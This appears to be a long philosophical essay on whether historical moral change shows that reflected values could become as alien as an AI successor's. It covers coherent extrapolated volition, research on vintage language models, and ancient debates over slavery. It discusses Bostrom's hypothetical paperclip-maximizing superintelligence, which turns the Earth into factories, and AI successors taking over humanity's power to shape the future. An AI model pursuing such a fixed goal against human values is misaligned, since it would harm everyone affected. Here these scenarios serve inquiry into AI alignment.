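# Historical moral change as evidence of how alien reflected values can become

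## The question and the senses of "alien"

Moral change is a lasting shift in what a society approves, forbids or cares about, whether or not it is an improvement. Such shifts are common in history. Societies that produced much of what people now admire also kept slaves, burned heretics and flogged thieves, and most of their members thought this was normal. In *Axiological Futurism*, which argues for studying the future of values systematically, Danaher points out that many of our ancestors' moral beliefs are bigoted by modern standards, and that we probably hold beliefs they would find abhorrent.

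Some writers take this as a lesson about artificial intelligence. If people today could think about their values for a very long time, with far better information, they might end up with values that look as strange to us now as ours would have looked to our ancestors. Those values would still be ours in some important sense. An AI successor, meaning an AI or a civilisation of AIs that takes over humanity's power to shape the future, might also have strange values. If strangeness is no reason to reject our own considered values, is it a reason to reject the AI's? The economist Robin Hanson, who holds that fear of AI is mostly fear of the future, suspects it is a weak one. Whether he is right depends largely on what "strange" means and on how the new values came about.

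### Reflected values and value drift

The reflected values of a person or society are what they would value with full relevant knowledge, clear reasoning and time to think, by standards of reasoning they accept. The best-known formulation is in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky for what a very powerful AI should aim at. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* starts with an example in which Fred wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. He guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box A has done what he said without helping him. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is box A and his volition is box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

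Coherent extrapolated volition applies the same idea to all of humanity and to much harder questions. It is what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were", and had grown up more closely together. "Coherent" means that the AI should act on these wishes only where people's wishes agree strongly enough. The process has to start from the standards people have now. One can ask what Fred would count as wisdom if he knew more, and then ask the wiser Fred the same question, but one cannot start from an ideal that Fred has no way to reach. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had sketched a similar idea a year earlier in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003). He suggested asking a superintelligence to estimate how we would have judged an outcome after long and careful deliberation, with better memory and intelligence.

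Reflection may not have a single end point. Yudkowsky calls it "spread" when the extrapolation is unpredictable, and he expects that Fred would end up wanting different things in slightly different histories. So "our reflected values" may refer to a range of possible outcomes, some of which might look bad by the standards of others.

Value drift is moral change caused by something other than reflection, such as economics, conquest, fashion or selection between cultures. Much historical moral change looks like drift. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, gives the example of bastardy, which carried heavy moral weight in England until the early twentieth century and now carries arguably none. Chastity has lost much of its weight in the West since the 1960s. Hopster takes seriously the view that morality evolves under social pressure, with norms often responding to the problems of living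 together. On that view, a society's morals could change greatly without anyone thinking harder than earlier generations did. The boundary between drift and reflection is blurry, though, because Hopster also describes moral evolution as a kind of societal learning, and people who notice that an old rule no longer solves any problem have learned something.

The distinction matters because reaching a strange value by thinking would give us a reason to take it seriously that reaching it by accident would not. If past moral change was mostly accidental drift, perhaps we should respond to the historical record by worrying more about our descendants rather than less about AI.

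### Four senses of "alien"

People who call future values alien may mean any of four things, and history is much better evidence for some than for others.

In the mildest sense, alien values are *unforeseen*. Nobody had thought of them, but people might not have objected if they had. Hopster's example is sustainability, which people articulated clearly and endorsed widely only in the last decades of the twentieth century. A medieval farmer who had seen exhausted soil would probably have needed little persuading of its value.

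Values can also be *condemned at first sight*. Yudkowsky imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led there. He expects that something in our own future would likewise horrify us "no matter how good things get". But it is more useful to know what a visitor from the past, such as Benjamin Franklin, would think after a year or two of asking questions than how he would first react.

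Values are *incomprehensible* if no one, including the people who hold them, can see what is good about them. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer, who cares about hunting and becoming chief, with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a huge random board in Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules) could end with every cell off. The hunter-gatherer would presumably see no point in the question, though some years of schooling might change that. In any case, the computer scientist sees the point. Yudkowsky has a harder case, in which our unimaginably distant future selves attach enormous value to cheesecake for no reason we can grasp, but they presumably know what they like about it.

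Finally, values can be *rejected even after reflection*. An enemy's cause is the clearest example, because a person can understand it without accepting it. In *Isaiah Berlin on pluralism*, the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin (1998) held that the number of human values is finite, "let us say 74, or perhaps 122, or 26", and that anyone with enough imagination can see why a person might pursue any one of them. He found the Nazis' values detestable and thought that people had to fight them, by war if necessary, but he refused to call the Nazis insane. He could see how someone with enough false beliefs might come to think those values the only salvation. Since he already understood this, further explanation would not have made him accept Nazism.

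People may also accept a future at first but reject it on reflection. Bostrom warns of a "false utopia", a future that we might now judge desirable but that has permanently lost things essential to human flourishing. By the time people had thought about it carefully enough to reject it, it might be too late.

### The paperclip example

The standard example of values that are both incomprehensible and unacceptable after reflection is Bostrom's imaginary superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. A well-meaning team might create it by making a mistake in designing its goals. It would turn the Earth, and then increasing portions of space, into paperclip factories. The reference entry *Paperclip maximizer* explains that paperclips were chosen because they have little apparent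 danger or emotional load, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, so the example isolates the possibility that a highly intelligent agent could have more or less any goal.

The goal is easy to understand in the sense that anyone can state it and predict roughly what the machine will do. But people cannot find anything good in it, even those who are ready to see value in very unfamiliar minds. This verdict does not seem to depend on modern opinions. Yudkowsky remarks that Fred, whom he also imagines as a hunter-gatherer, may not know what a paperclip or a solar system is, but would still not want anyone to build an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips. This is an appeal to intuition, though a strong one.

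More thinking would not change the paperclip machine's goal. Bostrom argues that an agent judges its options by the goals it has at the time. If its top goal is X, and coming to want Y instead would make X less likely, it has no reason to change. So paperclips could be the machine's reflected value, by its own standards. Bostrom adds that the argument need not apply to humans, who have many competing drives and often no identifiable top goal. This is also why human reflection can lead to new values.

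None of this describes AI systems that people have built. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, "doesn't seem like a paperclipper" because it understands human values and can explain why turning the galaxy into paperclips would be bad. That is a fair objection to the crudest version of the story, but it doesn't settle whether such a system shares human values. Bostrom's superintelligence would also understand them very well without sharing them.

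Comparing the paperclips with the historical examples shows a gap in the argument from history. People in 1800 would not have foreseen the America of 2000, and they would condemn parts of it at first sight. The objection to the paperclip machine is that its values are incomprehensible and that we would still reject them after reflection. Yudkowsky's scale of "distance" measures how hard it would be to explain a person's extrapolated volition to her as she is now. At short distance she would readily agree. At medium distance she would need long education and argument before the conclusion became obvious in retrospect. At long distance it would strike her as "blankly incomprehensible". The scale has no point for values she would reject after reflection, because it applies only to her own reflected values, which (leaving spread aside) are by construction the ones she would accept.

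Even so, Yudkowsky is wary of incomprehensibility. He would give our distant future selves strong power to warn us off something, but much less power to make us do something whose point we cannot see. He writes that he could imagine handing the world to an incomprehensible volition, but "I would want there to be a comprehensible reason."

Our ancestors' horror at our values supports the inference from history to AI only if it would have survived our knowledge and plenty of time to reflect. If they would have come to agree with us, history shows how misleading first reactions are, but not that a machine could reflect and still want to make paperclips. If they would still have disagreed, then humans too can end up with values that other humans reject after reflection, which makes the comparison with AI much more serious.

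### What changes when people condemn a practice

A society that turns against something it used to do may have changed its factual beliefs, its view of which beings count morally, or its basic values. In the last case, something people once prized or abhorred for its own sake no longer matters to them.

In his wartime BBC talks, the Christian writer C. S. Lewis used witch executions to argue that factual beliefs can change while a moral principle stays the same, as Splice Today's *The Case for Witch-Hunts* (2014) recounts. Someone had asked him whether the execution of witches in England three hundred years earlier was an example of his universal rule of right conduct. Lewis answered that we have stopped only because we do not believe in witches. He said that if we really thought some of our neighbours had sold themselves to the devil and were using the powers they got in return to kill people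 or drive them mad, we would agree that they deserved to die.

Lewis was partly right. The belief in witches explains much of what the witch-hunters did, and no one needs a new value to stop executing people for an impossible crime. But standards of proof and ideas about punishment have changed too. The witch-hunters killed people on evidence that no modern court would accept, and someone who came to believe in witchcraft tomorrow could still object to that. Britain has also abolished the death penalty for murder since Lewis spoke, so a British judge who was certain of a witch's guilt would send her to prison.

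Lewis's pattern extends to some much uglier cases. Berlin thought the Nazis were "totally misguided about the facts", for instance in believing that some beings are subhuman. If he was right, the apparent dispute about who counts morally is partly a factual mistake, and better knowledge would reduce it. Yudkowsky similarly expects better knowledge and clearer thinking to remove many disagreements across humanity, because many of them rest on different guesses about simple questions of fact.

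The range of beings who count morally can nonetheless change without a discovery. Danaher's main historical example is the view, once standard in most societies, that slaves and women were morally inferior to property-owning men. Some people defended that view with false claims about what slaves and women could do, but others could have known that slaves suffer and thought their suffering mattered less. Danaher also distinguishes a change in a value from a change in how people understand it. Two generations can both care about justice while only the later one thinks justice requires progressive taxation. Such changes look dramatic in the law but may leave the basic value unchanged.

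The pattern fits worst where nobody was wrong about anything obvious. An English villager in 1900 and one today could agree on every fact about a child born to unmarried parents and still disagree about whether the birth was a disgrace. Sincerity is a subtler example. Berlin thought people began to value it only in the eighteenth century or later. Before that, he says, a heretic's sincerity earned him no credit and if anything made him more dangerous, because being right was what mattered. Berlin links the change to the spread of the idea that a question can have more than one answer. That is a belief, so perhaps Lewis could count this case in his favor, but it is a philosophical belief that no observation would settle.

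Lewis's explanation is therefore only a good first thing to check. The more moral change it explains, the more likely it is that ancestors with our information would have agreed with us. Where basic values changed, we cannot assume that better information alone would have led them to agree.

### Evidence that reflection caused a change

Reflection and drift can look very similar in the historical record. In either case, a practice may exist, someone may argue against it, and a century later it may be gone. Three further observations would make it more likely that the argument helped end the practice.

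If reflection caused a moral change, the arguments for it should have appeared before opinion or law moved. Arguments that appear only afterwards look like justifications. But timing proves little by itself. Danaher, citing Aristotle's *Politics*, notes that some people may always have disputed the doctrine that certain human beings are morally inferior. Slavery outlived Aristotle by more than two thousand years, so objections alone were not enough to end it.

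It would be more telling if the reasons persuaded people against their own interests. A merchant with no money in slaves loses nothing by deciding that slavery is wicked, and may gain if his competitors own some. A planter who frees his slaves because of a pamphlet loses money, so his change of mind is harder to explain by self-interest. Argument might still have caused a change that benefited the people who made it, because people sometimes profit from acting on good reasons.

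People who changed should also endorse the change afterwards, as in the example of Fred and his boxes. If Fred takes box A, he will later wish he had taken box B, but if he takes box B, he will be satisfied. This asymmetry matters because converts of every kind and victims of indoctrination also tend to approve of what they have become. Better evidence would come from people who can still state their old reasons fairly, have been drawn to both positions, and do not want to go back. Sometimes no such people exist. Average opinion can also shift without anyone changing their mind, through cohort replacement, in which older people die and younger people with different views take their place.

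## How past people might react to the present

We can't ask someone from 1790 whether the present would stop seeming strange after a few years of living in it. Writers have instead imagined such a person, and more recently researchers have trained language models on old text and questioned the models. So far, both methods have produced little beyond first reactions.

### Franklin's visit and the accurate pessimists

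In *Eutopia is Scary* (2009), Yudkowsky imagines dropping Benjamin Franklin into the early twenty-first century. He thinks Franklin would be "amazed, disgusted, and frightened", and that anyone who doubts this overestimates how normal the present is. He also thinks Franklin was probably intelligent and forward-looking enough to agree that life has improved.

Someone from the past could be both delighted and appalled by the present, partly because the two reactions may be about different things. Franklin could be delighted by antibiotics and still find our sexual morals disgraceful. If he agreed that life was better on the whole, we would not know whether he had accepted any of our values or just thought the medicine outweighed the morals he still rejected.

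Yudkowsky supports the guess with examples of how the past looks to us. A film from around 1950 may show a man slapping a woman, and one popular entertainment of the sixteenth century was setting a cat on fire. He finds old films more alien than modern ones set hundreds of years in the future. He expects that a future that turned out well would disturb us in a similar way, because it was better. But he calls "I shock you therefore I'm right" an annoying non sequitur, and points out that very few of the changes that would discomfort us are improvements.

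He also tried a version of the experiment on himself. While inventing a setting for a story, he added every idea he could think of that was arguably good but offended him. The resulting world had no textbooks, and talking about science in public was unacceptable for the same reason that people don't give away the end of a film. This went against his ideal of science as public knowledge. After a while he began to wonder whether abolishing textbooks might be a good idea, and whether personal competition, which he would previously have condemned as zero-sum, might be a legitimate motive.

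So at least one person's disgust faded as he thought about what disgusted him, but this is only weak evidence about reflection. Yudkowsky included only ideas he could already see some case for, and he says he had to resist the imaginary world's appeal. People also get used to bad things, so his disgust may have faded through familiarity.

We also have real reactions from people who saw a change coming and argued against it. Many of them predicted correctly, though modern writers often cite them to show that panics come to nothing. Socrates worried that writing would damage people's memories. Civilisation survived, but educated people did stop learning long poems by heart. Opponents of easier divorce expected more marriages to break up, and more did. Opponents of tolerating homosexuality expected other sexual rules to loosen afterwards, and by their standards they did. Seeing the present would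 confirm many of these pessimists' fears, although they got plenty of details wrong and tended to expect more ruin than came and to miss the benefits.

An opponent of divorce reform who foresaw the rise in divorce is in one respect better evidence than Franklin's imagined disgust, because he knew about the consequence he objected to. His view is therefore harder to explain as a false belief about the facts, which is how C. S. Lewis explained witch trials. But he could have been ignorant of a great deal else, including how people in miserable marriages would feel about being able to leave and how their children would turn out. Like Franklin in the imagined case, he was judging before he had lived with the results. Twenty years of living with them might have changed his mind or made him more certain.

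### How vintage language models work

A language model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a large body of text. A vintage language model learns only from text written before a chosen date. The phrase comes from the AI researcher Owain Evans. In his talk *Vintage Large Language Models*, he gave time travel as one motive for building them, since people could talk with something like a person from 1700. Evans warned that the evidence would be skewed towards the groups who left diaries and recorded conversations. He also doubted that anyone could keep later influence out completely, because what we have kept from the past depends on what we later came to care about.

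In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth train their Ranke-4B models only on text that predates a fixed year. Telling a modern model to pretend that the year is 1914 would be much cheaper, but they object that modern models "cannot forget". Such a model has learned from text written after 1914, and no prompt can fully remove the hindsight.

In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tested whether prompting alone can make a modern language model write like people of the past. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, passages from books published between 1905 and 1914, told it the dates and asked it to continue in the same style. A second model, which they had trained to estimate publication dates, most often dated the continuations to the twenty-first century. Supplying twenty examples instead of one didn't help. When the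 researchers asked modern models questions that people in 1914 would have answered differently, up to a fifth of the answers contained signs of modern authorship, such as a remark that something was not yet known in 1914.

Further training on period passages worked better, but experts asked to pick the authentic passage from four answers still chose correctly 56 percent of the time. They chose the specially trained model's imitation 30 percent of the time.

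Prompting by date also distorts values. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) asked four current models how people in 40 countries would have answered survey questions in particular years, then compared the results with the World Values Survey, which has asked real people such questions for decades. The models showed only part of the change since about 1999 and rarely reproduced reversals in a country's values. A model with this fault would tend to make people of the past seem to be moving toward our values, only more slowly, which is a serious problem if we want to know whether they would have come to agree with us.

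The best-known vintage model is Talkie. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose that cutoff because works published before then are in the public domain in the United States. All the text had to be transcribed from paper, which introduced errors. For the same amount of computation, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached 30 percent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. Newer transcription software makes fewer errors, but it sometimes inserts modern facts.

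Some later information still got into Talkie's training data. An old book may have a new introduction, or a library may have recorded too early a date for a newer text. Levine and colleagues built a filter to catch such documents, but an earlier, smaller version of Talkie could still name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list some of his legislation. The 13-billion-parameter version has learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

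A second kind of leakage comes from teaching the model to hold a conversation. The developers began with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and similar works. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.6, a modern Anthropic model, to judge how well Talkie followed instructions, and trained Talkie on the preferred answers. They finished with artificial conversations between Talkie and another Claude model. They acknowledge that this shapes Talkie's behaviour anachronistically. After the process, the smaller version wrote in the style of numbered-list articles on websites.

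Even so, the answers often sound as if they come from another period. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* reports that when Talkie was asked about a second world war, it replied that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", but warned of "smouldering animosities" in Europe. In its description of 2026, steamships link London and New York in ten days.

TypewriterLM has an earlier cutoff, 1913, and stricter rules. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained the 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913, almost 98 percent of it from books in Harvard's library. They removed ownership stamps, catalogue numbers and other traces of modern handling. In conversational training, each answer could use only words from one pre-1913 passage, plus a short list of words like "the" and "thou". Modern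 AI still helped write some of the questions and select the examples.

To check the cutoff, they measured the probability each model assigned to descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The vintage models assigned lower probabilities to events after the cutoff, while a modern model showed no such drop. Other researchers have begun to build vintage models in other languages. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), for example, describes a Classical Chinese model with a knowledge cutoff.

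### Talking to 1930

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) used Talkie to study the illusion of moral decline in people living now. This illusion is the widespread belief that people used to be kinder, more honest and generally better than they are today. The psychologists Adam Mastroianni and Daniel Gilbert had found this belief in many surveys, even though people's ratings of their contemporaries' morality have stayed roughly level for as long as pollsters have asked.

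The researchers recruited 240 people in the United States and Britain and randomly assigned 121 to Talkie and 119 to GPT-5.5, a modern OpenAI model. Participants first rated how much people today, 20 years ago and 100 years ago valued being "kind, honest, nice, and good", on a scale from 1 to 7. They then learned which kind of model they had, chatted with it briefly and played a prediction game. In each of four rounds, they saw an unfinished sentence about a contested practice and guessed whether the model had called the practice good, bad or neither, and for what reason. They had up to three attempts per sentence, with feedback. After the game and another conversation, they repeated the ratings. The median session took 22 minutes.

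The sentences came from a pool of twelve, which the researchers adapted from old survey questions. They covered:

- paid work by married women, and women in high political office
- contraception, abortion and sex before marriage
- same-sex relations, and the employment of an openly homosexual teacher
- marriage between people of different races
- the death penalty, euthanasia and the physical punishment of children
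- police permits for buying a gun

Talkie and GPT-5.5 took opposite sides on ten of the twelve questions. Talkie's answers supported the death penalty for murder on the grounds that no punishment could be too harsh for so dreadful a crime. They described hitting a misbehaving child as justifiable because it prevents him from doing worse, and interracial marriage as unsuccessful because "differences of race are hostile to harmony in marriage". Since a language model can answer the same question differently each time, the researchers sampled each answer 25 times and generally used the most common position. Talkie's answers on euthanasia and physical punishment included both positions.

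The count of ten exaggerates how far apart the periods are in general, because the researchers deliberately chose contested subjects. The count also depends on restricting GPT-5.5 to two options, which the researchers did because it had declined to take a side in 94 of 300 initial attempts.

Eight of the questions came from Gallup polls, and Talkie's verdicts matched the majority in the earliest available poll on five of them. Random guessing would match at least five about 36 percent of the time. Without abortion, where the old poll asked about a specific case, the score is five out of seven. The comparison is loose because Gallup began polling only in 1935 and some of these polls date from the 1960s. Where Talkie and a poll disagree, the model's answer may not reflect 1930 opinion, or public opinion may have changed between 1930 and the poll.

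Yakura and colleagues write that talking to such a model does not establish what the people of its period believed. The model extrapolates from texts that literate, well-connected people wrote and institutions preserved, which leaves out most of the population.

The effect on participants was clearer. Those who talked to Talkie lowered their average rating of people 100 years ago from 5.49 to 4.66, while the GPT-5.5 group lowered theirs from 5.54 to 5.39. Ratings of people today barely changed in either group. Talkie's users had initially rated people of the past 0.80 points higher than people today, and this gap disappeared. The share of them who thought people today cared less about being good than people did a century ago fell from 61 to 41 percent, compared with 54 to 50 percent in the other group.

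The experiment shows that encountering old opinions can lower people's view of the past, but not that the lower view is more accurate. Participants rated kindness and honesty, but their conversations were mostly about sex, race, women and punishment. A man in 1930 who disapproved of mixed marriages may have valued honesty as much as anyone does now. The researchers raise this possibility, and note that participants steered their questions towards the subjects where old attitudes look worst. They also measured the effect only minutes after the conversation, and the two models differed in size, style and ability as well as in date.

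The experiment also reverses Franklin's visit, since modern people encounter strange values from the past. Talkie's users were more likely than the control group to say they had seen a new perspective, but there was little sign that they had reconsidered their own values more than the control group had. One user did wonder "what we believe now that future generations will find shocking". Twenty-two minutes is a short time for people to change their values, and a visitor from the past would presumably need longer too.

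### How well the models represent the past

The historian Benjamin Breen (2026), in *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?*, asked Talkie-1930 100 times what year it was. The median answer was around 1860, although the model's name suggests a speaker living in 1930. One answer named Buchanan as the current president and Lincoln as his expected successor. When Breen asked about its profession and home, the answers overwhelmingly described a man, often in London, and typically a physician, a journalist or a gentleman. Breen concludes that Talkie is more like a loose index of ideas from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries than a machine for talking to someone from 1930. A single answer to a moral question, such as one about marriage, could therefore mix the views of several generations.

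*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a more systematic test, with 866 questions drawn from 187 English-language texts of 1831 to 1930. Most of the questions specify a point of view, such as that of an Indian nationalist historian writing in 1922. One scoring method compares the probability a model assigns to the authentic answer with the probabilities it assigns to wrong or anachronistic ones, and Talkie scored highest on this measure. In the other, the model writes its own answer, and a modern AI judge compares it with real historical passages and with imitations.

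The best models on the hardest written questions were modern ones. GPT-5.6 scored 71.7 and GPT-6 Astra 71.4, on a scale where authentic text scores about 90, while the conversational version of Talkie scored 32.9. None was fully persuasive. The modern models now imitate the style of a given year very closely, but they exaggerate whatever differs from present norms. For example, characters say "thee" and "thou" when they shouldn't, and female characters are too pious.

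A modern model asked what Franklin would think of us can produce a fluent, horrified Franklin, but his horror may be a caricature based on modern ideas about his century. Talkie's answers draw much more on old text, but it writes poorly and doesn't consistently write from one period. The researchers suggest that reasoning models, which can often spot the faults in their own imitations, may be the first to produce convincing ones. Even a convincing imitation would leave open whether the person would have changed his mind.

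### Tracking moral change over nine centuries

In an earlier project, *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to model the change itself. They collected 38 gigabytes of text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century and made two models for each century. They put moral questions to each model and summarised its answers as 19 numbers, covering things like how it chose between conflicting moral rules. They could then represent the history of values as a path through a 19-dimensional space.

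The researchers set three tasks for an AI that moves through the centuries one at a time: keeping up with current values, anticipating later ones, and interacting with a simulated population whose values it also influences. They included the last task because they worry that AI trained on today's opinions could help entrench today's mistakes. For anticipating later values, they compared simply updating to each new century with extrapolating the trend. Which approach did better depended on the training method, and the simplest form of extrapolation generally did worse than one of the alternatives. They call the results "merely exploratory and far from conclusive".

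The models are also weak stand-ins for historical people. Each started as Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, and received extra training on one century's text, so even the thirteenth-century model had already learned from modern writing. The researchers report that the models reflect historical trends in values only to a limited extent.

Even with perfect models, the score would measure closeness to whatever values came later. An AI could score well by predicting that people would stop caring about bastardy, without any information about whether they had good reasons to stop. *Can Language Models Forecast Human Value Evolution?* (Ghenis, 2026) has the same limitation, though it uses survey data instead of old books. Forecasting can help show whether future values are unforeseen, but it provides much less evidence about whether we would accept them after reflection.

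### Arguing with a vintage model

The obvious next step is to test whether new facts or moral arguments change a vintage model's verdicts. No published study seems to have done this. Yudkowsky once imagined a similar conversation with Archimedes over a device called a chronophone. Participants in the Time Machine experiment often challenged Talkie's reasoning, and pointed out that it endorsed equality in the abstract but judged particular groups differently. The researchers did not measure whether these challenges changed its answers.

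They do propose a related study, which would train one version of Talkie on text up to 1950 and another on similar text with the Second World War removed, then compare the two. Underwood and colleagues suggested in 2025 training models with and without a particular group of writers, such as the novelists who wrote about the "New Woman" around 1900, to see how much those writers affected opinions about marriage. Either design would test the influence of events or books on a model. Researchers would have to invent much of the text for the version without the war, since nearly everything written in the period refers to the war, and nobody could check the result against a real history.

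A simpler, more direct test would be to sample Talkie's verdict on interracial marriage many times, then repeat the question after adding one of the following: evidence that such marriages are as happy as others, an argument from a principle Talkie already endorses, an equally long argument for the opposite conclusion, or irrelevant text. Researchers would have to use arguments that a reader in 1930 could follow. If the evidence about happiness changed the verdict much more than the irrelevant text did, this would suggest that the objection, as expressed in old writing, rests largely on a factual claim. Talkie's stated reason, that racial differences are hostile to harmony in marriage, looks like such a claim. If an argument from equality changed the verdict, the writing of the period may already contain premises that lead towards the modern view. If nothing changed it, the disagreement might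 be more fundamental, or the model might just be bad at following arguments.

Language models change their moral verdicts too easily. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that shifting the perspective of a scenario flipped modern models' verdicts 21 to 27 percent of the time. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that training models on their own moral arguments made them decisive but pliable. It also distinguishes whether a verdict stays the same when the options are reordered from whether it withstands a user's premises, which a test could easily confuse. If Talkie gave way to every argument, we could learn nothing about 1930 from it, so the opposing argument is essential. Running the test on the "modern twin" that Levine and colleagues built, which has the same design as Talkie but learned from web text, would also help. If both models shifted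 equally in response to everything, the likely cause would be general pliability.

A subtler problem is that Talkie's training text includes reformers as well as their opponents. Breen found that more modern or more antiquated wording in a prompt drew on different parts of that text, so the same request could produce a Victorian poem or one from the 1920s. An argument for women's rights might similarly make the model continue in the voice of someone who had always agreed, which would look the same as persuasion.

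A well-controlled test could therefore show which modern conclusions people could have reached from ideas already written down by 1930, and which ones need new facts. But it could not show what Franklin or Aristotle would have concluded after a year of asking questions. A person who thinks for a year remembers what he used to believe and can say whether he is glad to have changed his mind. Talkie loses coherence over long conversations, and in each new one it forms its verdict again from the same text.

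## Slavery and the arguments that preceded its abolition

Slavery is probably the example that writers on moral change use most often. Most large ancient societies practised it, and today no country permits it by law. Abolition is not fully incomprehensible, because people now can say what is wrong with slavery. The surviving texts suggest that people in slave societies could also see the point of abolition. If they had been unable to, their situation would have been closer to an encounter with a truly strange AI.

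### Ancient defenders and critics

Aristotle set out the best-known defence of slavery in *Politics*, around 350 BC. He begins with the household, which needs tools. Tools can be lifeless, like a ship's rudder, or living, like the ship's lookout. He calls a slave a living possession that helps its owner to live. He adds that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave and plectrums could play the lyre by themselves.

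So far this shows only that slaves are useful. Aristotle then defines a natural slave as a human being who by nature belongs to someone else, and asks whether anyone fits the definition. He argues that some things rule others throughout nature, as the soul rules the body, people rule tame animals and men rule women, and that this is good for the ruled too. He concludes that any people who differ from others as much as the body differs from the soul, and can do nothing better than physical work, are better off with a master. He says such people can follow reason in others but do not possess it themselves. In his view, when the slave is a slave by nature, master and slave have a common interest and are even friends.

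Aristotle's argument depends on the existence of natural slaves, but he has trouble identifying them. He says that nature intends to give slaves strong bodies and free men upright ones, but that the opposite often happens. The difference that matters is in the soul, which nobody can see, and he doesn't explain how a buyer could tell a natural slave from someone enslaved by bad luck.

Aristotle also reports that some of his opponents thought the difference between slave and free exists only by law, which makes the master's rule unjust. Many jurists attacked the custom that prisoners of war belong to the victors, because they detested the idea that greater strength gives one person a right to own another. Public Seminar's *What did Aristotle think about slavery* explains that other teachers in Athens held similar views. Aristotle partly agrees, saying that the war might have been unjust and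 that this custom would make slaves of even the highest-ranking men if they were captured and sold. Since many Greek slaves were captives or the children of captives, his theory, taken strictly, implies that much of the slavery around him was unjust.

Most of the disagreement with Aristotle over slavery is about facts, as C. S. Lewis argued was true of the witch trials. Evidence that slaves reason as well as their owners, and that looms can run themselves, would have refuted his main premises. It is harder to say whether he would then have stopped defending slavery.

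Aristotle was unusual in thinking that slavery was just. The philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Shame and Necessity* that the classical Greeks mostly did not try to justify it morally. According to the summary in Philobiblon's *A moral test*, they believed that their society could not work without slaves, hoped that they and their relatives would never be enslaved, and otherwise ignored the problem. Williams quotes a Greek comic poet who wrote that a slave has the same flesh as anyone else and that "no one was ever born a slave by nature". On this view, the slave had just been unlucky. Aristotle added that the bad luck was deserved. In Williams's summary, he thought that "nature provides the casting" for the roles that society needs people to fill.

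If Bernard Williams is right, the Greeks' existing values were enough for them to see that slavery was terrible for the slave. To give it up, they needed to believe that they could live without it and to care enough to try. This makes them less alien than the usual story suggests, but also harder to excuse, because they would have known the harm they were doing.

At least one ancient writer went much further than the jurists. Gregory, a fourth-century bishop of Nyssa in what is now Turkey, preached sermons on Ecclesiastes. In the fourth, he discussed a verse in which the speaker lists his possessions and says "I got me slaves and slave-girls". *A fuller extract from Gregory of Nyssa on the evils of slavery* (Pearse, 2019) reproduces the whole passage in translation.

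Gregory's argument starts from the creation story. God made human beings free and in his own likeness, and gave them authority over animals, but not over each other. A slave owner therefore makes laws in competition with God. Gregory says that even God would not enslave people, since he freed them when they were slaves to sin. He then asks how many coins the likeness of God is worth. God gave the earth to human beings, and a person's property is sold with him, so the buyer of a slave ought to pay for the islands and the sea as well. The owner's title is only a piece of paper, which worms might eat. Finally, Gregory argues that master and slave have the same ancestors and the same arrangement of guts, breathe the same air, feel the same pains, and will turn to the same dust.

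Hart (2009), in *The 'Whole Humanity'*, writes that no other known ancient text condemns slavery as fiercely as Gregory of Nyssa's sermon. Scholars disagree about what Gregory wanted. Huffmaster (2019), in *Slavery as Foil*, reads the sermon as a theological assertion rather than an abolitionist attack, written in a century that overwhelmingly accepted slavery inside and outside the church. Breedlove and Fogleman (2024), in *Mirrors of Death, Images of God*, describe a similar reading in which Gregory's main target is the vanity of the rich. They think this reading underplays how much he says about freedom, but they agree that he never asks for a change in the law. Other scholars connect the sermon with evidence that Gregory's family freed slaves.

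Gregory of Nyssa told a congregation that no human being can own another, in words that a pamphleteer of the 1780s could have used. His listeners may have thought this impractical or rude, but nothing suggests that it baffled them. Whether Gregory was an abolitionist has little bearing on how strange antislavery was. Slavery lasted another fourteen centuries, so something other than the arguments must explain when it was abolished.

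### Who turned first

Yudkowsky's *Archimedes's Chronophone* (2007) raises a puzzle about how anyone comes to oppose a practice that their whole society accepts. The chronophone is an imaginary telephone to the Greek mathematician Archimedes that transmits ways of thinking instead of words. A caller who says that women should vote is repeating what her own culture considers wise, so Archimedes hears what his culture considers wise, which is to install a virtuous tyrant. If she gives a careful philosophical argument that she designed to reach a conclusion she already held, he hears an equally careful case for the privileges of rich landowning men.

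The same problem applies to slavery. Anyone today can think of arguments against it because they already know which conclusion to reach. But someone looking for ways to persuade others against slavery has already turned against it, so at some point someone must have gone from supporting it to opposing it without setting out to do so. Yudkowsky suggests genuine doubt as a way out. A caller who has really wondered whether her own culture's methods are wrong can send that doubt to Archimedes, but the chronophone detects faked doubt.

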